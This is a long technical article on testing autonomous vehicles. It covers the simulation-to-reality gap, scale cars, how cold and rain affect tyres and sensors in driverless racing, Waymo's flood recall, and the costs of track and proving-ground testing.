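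A developer can find many of the failures that simulation misses by repeating on the track only the simulated passes in which the network's steering was most uncertain. Stocco and colleagues measured the uncertainty in each network's steering by running the network several times on the same image with parts of the network randomly switched off. Of the 86 tests that the simulated car passed, the real car failed 25. Repeating only the 42 tests with above-median uncertainty would have caught 21 of those failures, while a random choice of 42 would have caught about 12. In the four missed failures, the real car left the track and could not get back on.

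### What newer studies measure

GoMentum and *Mind the Gap!* are early results, and simulators and driving software have improved since. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried to find out which part of the gap causes most of the trouble. They again used a Donkey Car indoors, now with a depth sensor as well as a camera, and ran matching tests in four ways:

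| Set-up | Car's movement | What the sensors show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with virtual objects added |
| Real test | Real | Real |

Comparing the rows separates the effects of movement and sensing. If a fault appears in the real test but not with a real car and simulated sensors, the simulated sensors are the likely reason for the difference. Over hundreds of tests, errors in simulated sensing changed the car's behaviour more than errors in simulated movement did. Mixed reality came closest to reproducing the real failures.

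This seems to conflict with the importance of tyres at Monza, but the conditions were very different. The indoor experiment used a toy-sized car on a track four metres across, which does not test tyres as a race car does. At Monza, the controller followed a known path and did not have to recognise anything. Sensing should therefore matter most in slow, cluttered places, and tyres near the handling limit. The indoor experiment also provides little evidence about timing, because the researchers ran the driving software on the same workstation in all four set-ups.

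Many studies have examined the gap between simulation and reality, but most do not provide the evidence a safety assessor would need. In the 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 132 of the 235 studies compared simulation directly with reality. However, only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions or near misses, and only eight reported how often the car passed or failed, or how often a person had to take over. Many of the others measured how closely simulated images resembled real ones, which may make no difference to how the car drives. A small timing error, however, can determine whether it brakes soon enough.

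Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared sets of paired tests, with counts of all four combinations of passing and failing. Others could then check the results. They seldom can today, because 80% of the studies released no code, data or other materials. Regulators ask manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible, and these counts would be more useful evidence than realistic pictures.

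### How racing teams use simulation

Racing teams use simulation mostly to save track time and avoid crashes, and neither use requires simulation to guarantee safety. For the 2024 A2RL season, TUM built two simulators for different purposes. In the simpler one, several computers each ran a copy of the team's driving software, and the simulator sent each copy the other cars' positions. This setup skipped perception but needed so little computing power that engineers could run it on ordinary laptops at the circuit, where the network connection was poor.

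The other simulator also produced lidar, radar and camera data and the messages that pass between the car's electronic parts. TUM connected it to a test bench with the same type of computer as the race car. This let the engineers see how the software shared the processor under a realistic load and find timing problems that would not appear on a laptop.

The dry run before each test day could catch a faulty new feature before it damaged the car. It also predicted how the car should behave in every planned test, so the engineers would quickly notice if the real car did something else. Even an imperfect simulator is useful for this, because the engineers can investigate wherever its predictions differ from the car's behavior.

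A2RL also stages simulated races and reports 5,000 hours of simulation for 2025, though that figure alone does not show how much the teams learned. Simulated races between teams, such as the IAC's in 2021, have an advantage over private practice because each team races against software it did not write. This partly solves the problem that Hoffmann and colleagues found with racing against copies of their own software.

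#### What still surprised them

TUM recognised that some features were crucial only once it was testing the real car. Hoffmann and colleagues' list of these includes anti-lock braking, traction control, better gear changes and a program that warms the brakes by applying them lightly. The carbon brakes work poorly when cold, but engineers using a simulator that ignores brake temperature would see no need for such a program. TUM's engineers later added brake and tyre temperatures to their simulator.

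Cold tyres were a similar problem. The team measured grip at different temperatures on the track and built a model from the results. In the 2024 final, the model helped its car drive faster on cold tyres than its rivals and catch the cars that started ahead of it. The advantage came from track measurements, which the simulator then helped the team use.

The rival that braked early in the attack-and-defend event was harder to prepare for. TUM then ran extra simulations and won the final, but one race is not enough to tell how much the simulations helped.

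### An agent that learns inside a simulator

A racing agent published in August 2026 relies on simulation far more heavily. Shan, Lou and colleagues (2026), a team based mainly at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, describe it in *Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence*. They built the agent around a world model, a program that learns from data to predict what will happen next, in this case how the car will move, how much grip it can use and how rivals will respond. The data came from real races and tests at up to 256 km/h.

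Before each manoeuvre, the agent generates 36 possible trajectories and uses the world model to predict the outcome of each. It rejects those that end in a collision, a loss of control or leaving the track, and picks the best of the rest for safety and speed. TUM's 2024 software made one prediction for each rival, whereas this agent can account for how a rival may respond differently to each move.

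The agent also trains on situations that the world model generates, which helps with events that are rare in real races. Its collision rate in test encounters fell from 41.9% to 5.8% during training.

Shan and colleagues tested the agent in 358 simulated encounters of 20 seconds each, with two to four rivals nearby. It got through 88.3% of them without colliding, leaving the track or losing control, 29 percentage points better than a standard reinforcement-learning method. At that rate, an agent would get through five encounters in a row only about 54% of the time. The rivals had learned to drive by imitating real racing, which should make them more varied than copies of the agent, but racing against them can't show how a team's new software will drive.

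When the world model predicted a rival's position three seconds ahead, half of its predictions were within 0.78 metres, but the mean error was 2.55 metres. A mean so far above the median implies that some predictions were wrong by many metres, enough to put a rival on the wrong side of the track.

In one real event, a car accelerated suddenly in a tight corner after a safety-car period, on tyres below their best temperature, and spun. Shan and colleagues reproduced the spin in simulation and showed that the simulated car stayed under control if the software lowered its estimate of available grip in time. Simulation is useful here because engineers can replay a failure exactly and try several remedies. But whether the simulated result holds on real cold tyres depends on the tyre model, which Sagmeister and colleagues found to be the part of the simulator that matters most near the limit.

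The agent also kept a success rate close to 90% on circuits it had not trained on, including Suzuka in Japan. These circuits were simulated too, so the result shows that the agent can cope with new corners, but not whether it can cope with a new road surface. An older rule-based planner made the decisions in the real races that supplied the data. A convincing next test would put the new agent in the real car and repeat some of the simulated encounters at gradually increasing speeds, as TUM did when it practised overtaking.

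### Do scale cars narrow the gap?

A scale car such as those in RoboRacer has a real sensor, a real motor and a computer that can lag, so it exposes some faults that don't appear in a simulator. It can also crash many times in an afternoon. Most of the paired tests in *Mind the Gap!* ended with the car off the track, so they would have been very hard to run with a full-size car.

But a small car is not simply a large car seen from further away. On similar tyres, both can brake at about the same rate, so they need the same distance to stop from the same speed. For a car at a scale of 1 to $n$, that distance is $n$ times as long relative to its own length. To match the behaviour of a full-size car, the small one has to drive at

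$$v_{\text{small}} = \frac{v_{\text{full}}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The Donkey Car in *Mind the Gap!* had a top speed of 1.4 m/s. At one-sixteenth scale, this corresponds to 5.6 m/s, or 20 km/h, for a full-size car. That is closer to driving through a car park than to racing, so the experiment provides little evidence about driving at the handling limit.

Events also happen $\sqrt{n}$ times faster for the small car, so a delay of 0.1 seconds on a one-tenth-scale car does as much harm as 0.32 seconds on a full-size one. Small cars are therefore a severe test of slow software, but a team could spend months removing a delay that would be acceptable on a full-size car.

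Other differences between small and full-size cars have no simple conversion. A RoboRacer car has none of the downforce that lets a full-size race car brake at 20 m/s², and its lidar usually scans a single plane, so it cannot detect a kerb lower than the beam. A method that works in simulation and on a small car has transferred from software to a physical machine, but it may still fail on a full-size car. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed in 2026, only one examined whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute for a full-size car.

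## How weather limits testing

Rain or cold can stop a planned session, and the fog or snow that engineers want to test in may not come while they have the track. Race teams have mostly struggled with lost or altered sessions. A lack of bad weather is the bigger problem for developers of road cars, because people will expect to travel in those conditions.

### Why cold or wet slicks lose grip

Rubber grips a road by moulding to the rough surface and sticking to it, and cold rubber is too stiff to do either well. *Fast and Modular Autonomy Software for Autonomous Racing Vehicles* (Saba and colleagues, 2024), an account of one IAC team's software, gives 79°C as the minimum temperature at which racing slicks grip well. Betz and colleagues give an optimum of 80 to 100°C.

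TUM's tyres stayed well below that temperature at Indianapolis in 2021. At speeds of up to 60 m/s they gained less than 8°C a lap and peaked at 50°C. The air was 12°C on race day and the final allowed four warm-up laps, so tyres that started at air temperature could have reached only about 44°C before the first timed lap. Extra laps would not have helped much, because the forces on a tyre heat it, and a car on cold tyres has to corner gently, which produces little heat.

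The cold also made TUM's simulator less useful. Its tyre data came from warm tyres, so the engineers did not know how much grip to expect and had to find out on the track by raising the speed in small steps.

On a wet track, slicks have no grooves to carry the water away. Even a thin film keeps the rubber from sticking to the road, and in deeper water the tyre can ride up onto the surface, which engineers call hydroplaning. A rule of thumb from NASA's research on aircraft tyres puts the speed at which this starts at

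$$v \approx 6.35\sqrt{p}$$

where $v$ is in km/h and $p$ is the tyre pressure in kilopascals. A tyre at 150 kPa would start to hydroplane at about 78 km/h. Grooved tyres can go faster than the rule suggests as long as the grooves can clear the water, but a slick in standing water at 250 km/h has no chance.

### Why a damp oval stops a race

IndyCar, the main US single-seater series for human drivers, races in the rain on road and street courses but not on ovals. Dejewski reports in *Rain delays start of IndyCar's Gateway weekend* that small showers delayed practice at the Gateway oval because the series cannot run there on a damp surface.

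On a wet road course, drivers can switch to grooved tyres and brake earlier for corners that they would have slowed for anyway. On an oval, they corner at close to top speed, with a wall on the outside. Ignoring banking and downforce, cornering speed varies with the square root of grip, so if grip halved, a driver would have to take a 300 km/h bend at about 212 km/h. Anyone who misjudged a damp patch would hit the wall very hard.

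Heavy rain can stop a road-course event too. In May 2026, standing water at Indianapolis delayed qualifying, and then low cloud grounded the medical helicopter (Dejewski, in *IndyCar postpones IMS qualifying due to rain*). Driverless cars would also hydroplane, though a driverless series has less need for a medical helicopter.

A wet track also stays out of use after the rain stops. The Indianapolis oval takes two hours to dry, according to The Race's *Second day of Indy 500 practice cancelled* (2022). At Milwaukee in August 2026, rain stopped a race after 90 of its 250 laps, and by the time the rain ended, too little daylight remained to dry the oval (IndyCar's *Rain Forces Completion of Race One to Sunday at Milwaukee*, 2026). Sometimes drying fails. In Texas, officials ran jet dryers for several hours in high humidity before giving up (Speedcafe's *Wet conditions force IndyCar to postpone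 Texas*, 2016). At Nashville in July 2026, the track was nearly dry an hour and a half after the rain began, but then it rained again (Fox Sports' *INDYCAR Race At Nashville Postponed To Monday Due To Rain*). A team can therefore lose most of an expensive half-day on an oval to one shower.

### What cold and rain have done to driverless sessions

Before the IAC's event at Las Vegas in January 2022, the overnight temperature fell to about −1°C. The track was too cold for safe morning testing, so the teams tested in the afternoon, when the air reached about 10°C. Saba and colleagues' car spun that day with its tyres at 29°C. An operator in the pits had told the car to go about 32 km/h faster as it entered a corner, and the speed controller sped the car up without accounting for the bend. The rear tyres lost grip. The operator's screen did not show tyre temperatures, so the team added them afterwards.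 The only damage was a bent piece of suspension, and the team considered the run a success because it had found one of the tyres' limits.

Cold tyres worsened TII EuroRacing's crash in the semi-final against TUM, which Raji and colleagues (2023) describe in *er.autopilot 1.0*. The radar falsely detected an obstacle, and the planner made the car swerve. A safety program then braked hard because the car was pointing more than 6 degrees away from its planned path. At over 200 km/h, on tyres below their working temperature, the braking spun the car into the edge of the track. In simulation, the controller had recovered from similar situations with the safety program switched off. The team concluded that hard braking should probably be limited to low speeds and to cases where the car was not carrying out its commands properly.

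Ten months later the IAC raced at Texas Motor Speedway after a morning of heavy rain, with the track near freezing. The organiser said in a press release that this "proved the robustness" of the software (Indy Autonomous Challenge (2022)). Six teams raced, at up to about 225 km/h, but PoliMOVE, which won both in Texas and in Las Vegas that January, lists a top speed of 280 km/h for Las Vegas (Politecnico di Milano). Because the rain had fallen before the racing, the event is better evidence that the cars could cope with cold than that they could drive in the wet.

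A2RL lost a whole demonstration at Suzuka in November 2024 when a driverless car due to race against Daniil Kvyat spun its rear tyres on the formation lap and hit the barriers. Autosport reports that there had been some 20 days of testing at the circuit, but that the schedule left no time to bring out the second driverless car. A colder track than on the previous day and a long wait before setting off may both have contributed to the crash, according to T3's *After a first-lap crash there’s still a long way to go*. A2RL's director, Khurram Hassan, told T3 that the car was still a few months away from being able to warm its own tyres.

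The tests at Imola in July and August 2026 were the league's best chance to try real rain. Awan (2026), in *A2RL holds Europe’s first multi-car autonomous race at Imola*, counts nine days of testing, with rain and, at one point, hail. The organiser's Alessandro Tucci put it at ten days in Wilde (2026), *A2RL takes autonomous racing to the next level at Imola*. A newly fitted wet-weather kit let all five teams run, and they completed 38 laps between them, apparently all in the wet, or about 187 km and an average of fewer than eight laps per team. The cars could run in the rain, but without speeds or lap times it is hard to tell how well the software handled it.

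The organisers had deliberately kept the testing period short, and Tucci said they might shorten it further for the next new circuit. A shorter period makes the competition harder, but teams also lose a larger share of their testing time to each rainy day and experience a narrower range of weather.

### TUM's tyre-temperature model

Every A2RL session in 2024 started on cold tyres because the format included no separate warm-up. Hoffmann and colleagues write that the cars therefore spent a considerable part of the event on cold tyres.

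A model of the warm-up needs the car's cornering limit at many combinations of tyre temperature and speed. This data is slow to collect because the tyres spend little time at each temperature. A single run gives the engineers only a few corners at 40°C before the tyres reach 50°C. They also need runs in different air temperatures. TUM collected its data over the two-month test period.

The team then built the model into its trajectory planning, so that the planned speeds rose as the tyres warmed. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that tyres at 40°C give 80% of their full grip. If the software uses the correct figure, the car can corner at $\sqrt{0.8}$, or 89%, of its normal speed. If the software is set for full grip, the car slides off. If the engineers guess 70% to be safe, the car takes every corner at 84% of its normal speed, about 6% slower than it could, until the tyres warm up.

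In the 2024 final, TUM started third because of technical problems in the time trial, and won partly because its car was faster than the others on cold tyres. Hoffmann and colleagues credit the tyre model and the grip map together, so the result does not show how much the tyre model contributed alone. The advantage did not last. After the 2025 final, TUM's Markus Lienkamp said that Unimore had been getting faster in every test session, "especially on cold tyres" (Motor283).

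Ordinary road tyres work over a much wider range of temperatures than racing tyres, so TUM's numbers would not be useful for a driverless taxi. Its method might still be useful, since a road car also has to slow down when grip falls, though usually because of rain or ice rather than cold tyres.

### What bad weather does to sensors

Wet weather also makes it harder for a car to perceive its surroundings. Cameras, lidar and radar fail in different conditions, which is one reason many driverless cars carry all three.

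| Weather | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Drops blur the lens; wet roads reflect lights | Weaker echoes and some false points | Loses some range in heavy rain |
| Fog | Distant objects fade into grey | Loses range quickly; droplets return false points | Almost unaffected |
| Snow | Flakes clutter the image; settled snow hides markings | Flakes return false points near the car | Little affected, unless wet snow coats the sensor |
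| Spray | Hides the vehicle ahead | Can resemble a solid object | Mostly passes through |
| Low sun | Glare washes out part of the image | Sunlight adds noise in that direction | Unaffected |

The physics of fog gives an idea of how much range a lidar loses. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance over which a beam of light loses 95% of its strength. A lidar pulse has to reach the object and come back, so in fog with visibility $V$ the share of the light that survives a trip to an object at distance $R$ is

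$$T = 0.05^{\,2R/V}$$

In fog with 100-metre visibility, only 5% of a lidar's light gets through the fog to an object 50 metres away and back, and only 0.25% at 100 metres. Allowing also for the way echoes weaken with distance, a lidar that can just detect a large object at 200 metres in clear air would detect it at only about 48 metres in this fog. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² can stop within 48 metres from 86 km/h. On a wet road where it can brake at only 5 m/s², it has to slow to about 70 km/h to stop in the same distance.

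Radar waves are about 4 millimetres long, far larger than a fog droplet, so they pass through fog almost unchanged. Raindrops are closer to that size, so they weaken the signal more. Rain of 25 mm an hour removes roughly 90% of the power from a car's radar signal over a kilometre, which would reduce a range of 200 metres to about 165. But radar gives a much coarser picture than lidar, so a car that relies on it in fog may detect an object without identifying it.

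Both calculations leave out dirt and water on the sensor itself, which can be worse than the weather between the sensor and its target. They also treat the weather as uniform, whereas spray from a lorry comes and goes in seconds. Spray is a particular problem for software that tracks other vehicles, because a dense cloud behind a lorry can register as an obstacle that isn't there.

### Getting bad weather on demand

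A team that waits for bad weather may not get it. If each day has a chance $p$ of the right conditions, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one suitable day in nine days is $1-(1-p)^9$. This is 87% for rain that falls one day in five, but 17% for thick fog that forms one day in fifty.

In a rain or fog hall, engineers can set the conditions and repeat them exactly, which makes halls good for comparing two sensors. But halls are short. A car at 80 km/h crosses 100 metres in 4.5 seconds, so most tests have to be slow. Large drops also fall more slowly in a hall than in natural rain. A drop 4 mm across falls at nearly 9 m/s in nature but reaches only about 7 m/s after dropping 4 metres from a nozzle. At the same rainfall rate, the hall therefore has at least a quarter more of these drops in the air, and a lidar would lose more light than outdoors.

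Outdoor test roads with sprinklers allow cars to be tested at higher speeds, with real tyres on a wet surface. CINEA's *ROADVIEW* describes a car driving through artificial heavy rain on a track in southern Germany, in a four-year EU-funded project. The researchers hope their work will help make bad weather part of new-car testing. But on an open track, wind can blow the artificial rain about, and the sky behind it may be bright blue, which gives a camera much better light than a storm would.

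Simulated rain is the cheapest option, and engineers can add it to recordings of dry roads. A simple program weakens distant lidar points using a formula like the one above and adds false points near the car. This reproduces the average effect of rain fairly well, but often misses reflections in puddles, spray from other vehicles and drops running down a lens. Tyre grip is also difficult to simulate because it depends on the depth of water at each point on the road. Simulators need measurements of how weather degrades sensor data, which is the subject of research by Valentina Donzella, a ROADVIEW researcher at Queen Mary University of London.

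Carmakers have long taken prototypes to northern Sweden and Finland each winter to test them on real snow and ice. But engineers cannot choose the snowfall or repeat it the next day, and they get only one season a year. Dry snow at −20°C also behaves differently from the wet snow that sticks to sensors in milder cities, and tests on frozen lakes don't include commuter traffic.

### Floods and driverless taxis

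On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi drove into a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. The water swept it away, but nobody was hurt (The Washington Times (2026)). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles to fix their software. According to the recall documents quoted in ABC13's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), a car on a faster road "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports an estimate that all the recalled vehicles had the defect.

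According to the recall documents, the fault was in how the car responded to water it had detected, so a test of sensors in a rain hall would probably have missed it. Water depth is also hard to judge from above, because a smooth surface reflects much of a lidar's light away from the car. But a small difference in depth can determine whether a car floats. A two-tonne car with a footprint of 9 square metres starts to float when the water is about 22 cm above its floor, if none leaks in.

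Waymo's simulator could already generate a flooded cul-de-sac in February 2026, two months before the accident. But being able to simulate flooding does not ensure that a company tests the relevant conditions, and it is unknown whether Waymo had simulated a flooded 40 mph road.

While its engineers worked on a permanent fix, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps (The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026)). It also restricted access to faster roads where flash floods might occur, according to TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*. These measures changed the operational design domain (ODD) but left the car's ability to handle a flood largely unchanged.

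On 18 November, several Waymo taxis could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, and the company suspended its service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A Level 4 car must reach a safe state when it cannot continue, but a car that stops on a flooding street may block an ambulance or end up in deeper water. Stopping on a racetrack is much simpler because race control can halt the other cars.

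Five days later, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service before the next storm arrived, citing forecasts of severe rain and exceptionally high tides. City officials had also asked people to avoid unnecessary travel (ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026)). The decision was sensible, and it is the closest equivalent a taxi fleet has to a red flag in racing. It also means Waymo's safety record leaves out some of the worst weather, which human drivers' records may include.

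Leaving out storms probably has little effect on the overall comparison. Suppose that people do 2% of their driving in storms in which Waymo would not operate, and crash three times as often in them. The storms then raise the human crash rate by 4%, and excluding them would change Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes to about 81%. But the record provides no evidence of how safely the taxis would drive in those storms. It also includes little driving in snow, because the five cities it covers seldom get much. Fox Business reports that Waymo plans to bring its cars to Chicago, where snow is more common.

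## What testing costs and what the money buys

A single run in a full-size driverless race car costs thousands of dollars, and the risk of a crash probably accounts for more of that than hiring the circuit. At these prices a team can afford enough runs to find faults and train its engineers, but far too few to measure how often its software fails.

### Cars, tracks and crews

The IAC's president, Paul Mitchell, told Digital Engineering (2022) that each of its cars held over $1 million of hardware, software and other technology. Teams paid $300,000 for theirs. Sponsors donated much of the equipment, including the lidars, and the IAC covered part of the remaining cost. The series has since moved to a newer model, whose price may differ. Khaleej Times' *Look* (2025) prices A2RL's car at $25 million, but that figure is too unreliable to use, because the article cites no source for it and also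 gives a price for a steering wheel, which the car doesn't have.

Scale cars are far cheaper. *NeoRacer* (2026), a paper by the makers of a one-twelfth-scale car, gives that car's selling price as $2,700 and the price of an assembled RoboRacer car as $6,000. A university could buy 50 RoboRacer cars for the price of one subsidised IAC car.

Track prices vary almost as widely. The 2026 prices below come from High Plains Raceway's *2026 Track Rental Rates* and New Jersey Motorsports Park's *2026 Drivers Club Member Track Rental Program*, and the proving-ground price comes from Mcity's *How to schedule time on the test track*. The older prices come from MotorsportReg's guide for event organisers, *What goes into the cost of organizing an HPDE meet, track day*.

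| Site | Price per day | Year | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Plains Raceway, Colorado | $3,000 | 2026 | Testing only, up to four cars |
| Mcity proving ground, Michigan | $4,506 | Undated | Whole site; rate for members, academics and US agencies |
| New Jersey Motorsports Park | $7,500 | 2026 | Members' offer, including emergency services |
| Laguna Seca, California | $20,000 | 2017 | Cars of up to 105 decibels |
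| Circuit of the Americas, Texas | $50,000 | 2017 | Weekend |

Hiring the track may be less than half of the bill. At High Plains, an ambulance, nine marshals and a fire and towing crew would add $3,720 over eight hours, more than the track itself. Louder cars can also cost more. A summer weekday at Laguna Seca, where the IAC now races, cost $14,000 for cars of up to 90 decibels and $20,000 for louder ones. Prices have also risen. Mcity (2022) charged outside academics $3,127 a day, 31% less than the rate in the table.

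Imola has no list price for track hire. Under Formula Imola's *Regolamento Generale Autodromo Internazionale Enzo e Dino Ferrari* (2025), the charge is set for each booking, partly according to the environmental impact. The track is normally open for eight hours a day, and the operator can halt a session if noise outside the circuit exceeds set limits.

Staff add to the cost. TUM MIRMI says 19 team members and three mechanics worked in Abu Dhabi for the 2025 race, for over a week and on no more than four hours' sleep a night. At the $71 an hour that Mcity charged for a technician in 2022, an eight-hour day for 22 people would cost about $12,500. University teams probably pay much less, since students do a lot of the work.

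### Why teams guard their track time

Even a well-funded team can't buy unlimited time with the car. TUM had about two months with its car before A2RL's first final in 2024, and Hoffmann and colleagues describe several ways the team tried to save time. The engineers packaged their software so that an update downloaded only the parts that had changed. Their program for warming the brakes shortened the start of each run, which left more of the run for testing.

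TUM also built backups that let the car finish a run after something had failed. A safe stop protected the car but lost track time. With lidar and radar as alternative ways to locate the car, the team could complete some runs that it would otherwise have had to abandon. TUM added this redundancy because track time was short, but road cars need it too, since a failure could hurt someone.

The shortage had a less useful effect on Indiana University's IAC team. Ali and colleagues report that the team's car covered 325 km in 11 hours of practice on the track, an average of about 30 km/h. The car lapped Indianapolis at 200 km/h in the competition. At that speed it would have covered the practice distance in about an hour and forty minutes, so it must have spent most of the 11 hours standing still or driving slowly.

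The team therefore kept its software simple. It took the edges of the track from Google Earth, calculated a racing line in advance and used basic steering and speed controllers. This was enough for solo laps at up to 206 km/h. But the car relied on one main satellite receiver for its position, and Ali and colleagues warn that this could become a safety problem because the software had no smooth way to switch to another. Because track time was limited, the team had put getting the software working quickly ahead of building the kind of backups that TUM found so useful.

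A2RL's five teams had nine test days at Imola in 2026, according to EVs & Beyond. If the cars had run one at a time for eight hours a day, each team would have had about 14 hours. Sharing the track gives every team more time, but one team's crash stops the others' testing.

### The expected cost of a run

A simple formula shows how these costs combine:

$$C = \frac{D}{n(1-w)} + pR$$

Here $D$ is the cost of a day at the track, $n$ the number of runs in a good day, $w$ the chance that weather cancels the day, $p$ the chance of a crash in each run and $R$ the average repair bill. The first term is the track cost per run, including the cost of days lost to weather. The second is the average repair cost per run.

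| | Full-size race car | Scale car |
|---|---|---|
| Day at the track, $D$ | $25,000 | $100 |
| Runs in a good day, $n$ | 10 | 100 |
| Chance of losing the day, $w$ | 10% | 0 (indoors) |
| Chance of a crash per run, $p$ | 1 in 16 | 1 in 5 |
| Repair bill, $R$ | $200,000 | $50 |
| Expected cost of a run, $C$ | About $15,300 | $11 |

The scale-car figures are all assumptions, as are $n$ and $w$ for the race car. The race car's track cost is the $20,000 price at Laguna Seca plus $5,000 for services, which is within the range MotorsportReg gives. The crash rate comes from Indiana's team, which crashed once in 325 km of practice, or about 16 five-lap runs at Indianapolis.

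The estimate for repairs comes from racing with human drivers. RACER's *Arrow McLaren, A.J. Foyt Racing counting the costs from July chaos* (2024) describes five IndyCars damaged within a week of racing. At least four needed a new tub, the carbon-fibre shell around the driver. Replacing everything could have cost nearly $1 million, or about $200,000 a car. Driverless cars also carry expensive sensors, but many crashes do less damage than these. One IAC car that spun at Las Vegas bent only a piece of its suspension.

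On these figures, the risk of a crash accounts for $12,500 of the $15,300 cost of a run, and track hire for the other $2,800. This helps to explain why TUM rehearsed every test day in simulation. A rehearsal that halved the chance of a crash would save $6,250 a run, more than twice the run's share of the track hire.

The cost of a run with a full-size car is very uncertain. One crash in 16 runs is consistent with a true crash rate of anything from about 1% to 28%, which would put the cost between about $5,000 and $59,000 per run. It is much more certain that scale cars cost less. Even if every crash destroyed a $2,700 NeoRacer, a run would cost only $541.

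The formula leaves out wages and the price of the car. A $1 million car that lasted 200 runs would add $5,000 to the cost of each run. The formula also leaves out time spent waiting for parts, which may matter more. Gavin Ward, who ran the Arrow McLaren team, told RACER that one of its crashed cars might be repairable but would not be back that year. A similar crash could use up a team's whole two months. Hoffmann and colleagues add that each accident strains the rest of the car and makes later failures more likely.

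Proving-ground tests and simulation are cheaper still. Mcity can fit 48 ten-minute tests into an eight-hour day, at about $104 each if weather cancels one day in ten. This excludes damage, which is usually minor when a slow car hits a soft dummy. Simulating the 100,000 pedestrian scenarios in the earlier example would take about 1,700 computer-hours and, at an assumed $2 an hour, cost about $3,300, or three cents each. Running them at Mcity would cost $10.4 million.

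### How cost shapes the evidence

Few teams can afford to repeat a test often enough to learn a failure rate. Showing that a race car's chance of an unsafe result is below 1.3% requires 230 clean runs, which would cost about $3.5 million and take 26 booked days, nearly three times as many as the teams had at Imola. At Mcity's prices, 230 pedestrian tests would cost about $24,000 and take less than six days. The GoMentum researchers still ran only 23 such tests, so price isn't the only obstacle on a proving ground.

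High repair bills also make teams choose tests they expect to pass. Raising the speed in small steps is sensible when a mistake could cost $200,000, but most of the recorded runs are then easy ones. If a team reports 50 clean runs, an outsider can't tell from the number alone how many could plausibly have gone wrong.

The cost of accidents also makes organisers cautious. *ForzaETH Race Stack* (2024), which describes software for RoboRacer cars, argues that full-size cars are so expensive that only well-funded organisations can take part, and that competitions must restrict their formats to prevent expensive accidents. Full-size series have therefore concentrated on timed solo laps, while RoboRacer cars race each other without such restrictions.

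Racing between cars is the part of the sport most like traffic, so restricting it removes some of the most useful evidence. Such racing is also the most expensive part to test, because one mistake can wreck two cars. A2RL now holds full races, but its teams can afford only a few.

Small samples matter much less to a team looking for faults than to one estimating a crash rate. One crash was enough to show Indiana's team that the program passing messages around the car could freeze, but it gives only a very rough idea of how often the car would crash in future. A $15,000 run can therefore be good value if it reveals a fault, even though it is a very poor way to spend money on estimating a crash rate.

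### Is racing a cost-effective way to test?

Gan and Labi suggest that racing may be more cost-effective than other test sites for validating AVs, but they give no prices to support this. The estimates above allow a rough check. It should compare the cost per relevant event, because a cheap mile is of little use if nothing relevant happens in it.

With the invented frequencies used earlier, a car swerves at the handling limit once every 10 km in racing and once every million kilometres on the road. A 20 km run in a race car therefore includes two swerves, at about $7,600 each. At Mcity's 2022 charges of $537 a day for a vehicle and $71 an hour for a driver, supervised road testing costs about $5.50 a mile if the car averages 25 mph over an eight-hour day. At that rate, a developer would spend $3.4 million on driving for each swerve, though a large fleet would probably pay much less.

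Racing is therefore hundreds of times cheaper than road testing for this one situation. A proving ground is cheaper still, because engineers can stage a swerve on demand. At $104 a test, a staged swerve would cost about one-seventieth as much as one in a race car. The saving would be smaller at motorway speeds, which need a bigger site than Mcity. But an ordinary car on a wide, empty surface is also much less likely to need a $200,000 repair. Racing also can't test how a car responds to a child stepping into the road.

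Racing is better value than a proving ground when a test needs an opponent. To test against somebody else's software at a proving ground, a customer would have to find another team and persuade it to risk its car. A race supplies several such opponents, and the organisers and other teams bear much of the cost.

Gan and Labi's narrower claim, that racing is a cost-effective way to test the networks that carry data around a car, is more convincing. A network delay can appear on any lap, whatever the other cars are doing, and high speed quickly makes it obvious. But a developer could look for the same fault in hardware-in-the-loop tests without risking a car.

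Whether racing is good value also depends on who pays. An IAC team could buy a million-dollar car for $300,000 because sponsors and the organiser paid the rest. A carmaker with its own proving ground would get no such discount and would have to develop separate software for a race car.

### Who pays, and for what

Prize money can't explain why teams take part. A2RL's fund for 2024 was up to $2.25 million. A2RL's *Autonomous Car Race in Abu Dhabi, UAE* lists $1.5 million for the winner, $500,000 for second place and $250,000 for third. That averages $281,000 for each of the eight teams, but five would win nothing. The fund stayed the same for 2025, according to The Engineer's *Autumn return for A2RL autonomous motor racing*. It is also a small part of what the league must cost, since eight cars at the IAC's price of $1 million each would cost more than three times as much.

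Abu Dhabi's government pays for much of A2RL through ASPIRE, an arm of its Advanced Technology Research Council. The Indy Autonomous Challenge is a non-profit with a DARPA contract to improve AI training for autonomous systems. Performance Racing Industry's *Special Report* says the state of Indiana and industrial sponsors such as Cisco also back the challenge. These funders have different goals, and few need a measurement of road safety.

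ASPIRE wants public trust. In Arabian Business' *Human vs. machine*, Stephane Timpano, then ASPIRE's chief executive, named trust as the one remaining challenge. The article reports that the first season drew 12,000 spectators and a million viewers. Timpano also told Performance Racing Industry that the races might make people more comfortable with everyday features such as automatic emergency braking. The money buys attention, but a feat that impresses a crowd may be a poor test of the technology. In Las Vegas in January 2024, the IAC switched off the track lights and had one car pass another in complete darkness. That would be remarkable for a human driver, but darkness makes little difference to a car that detects others by lidar and radar.

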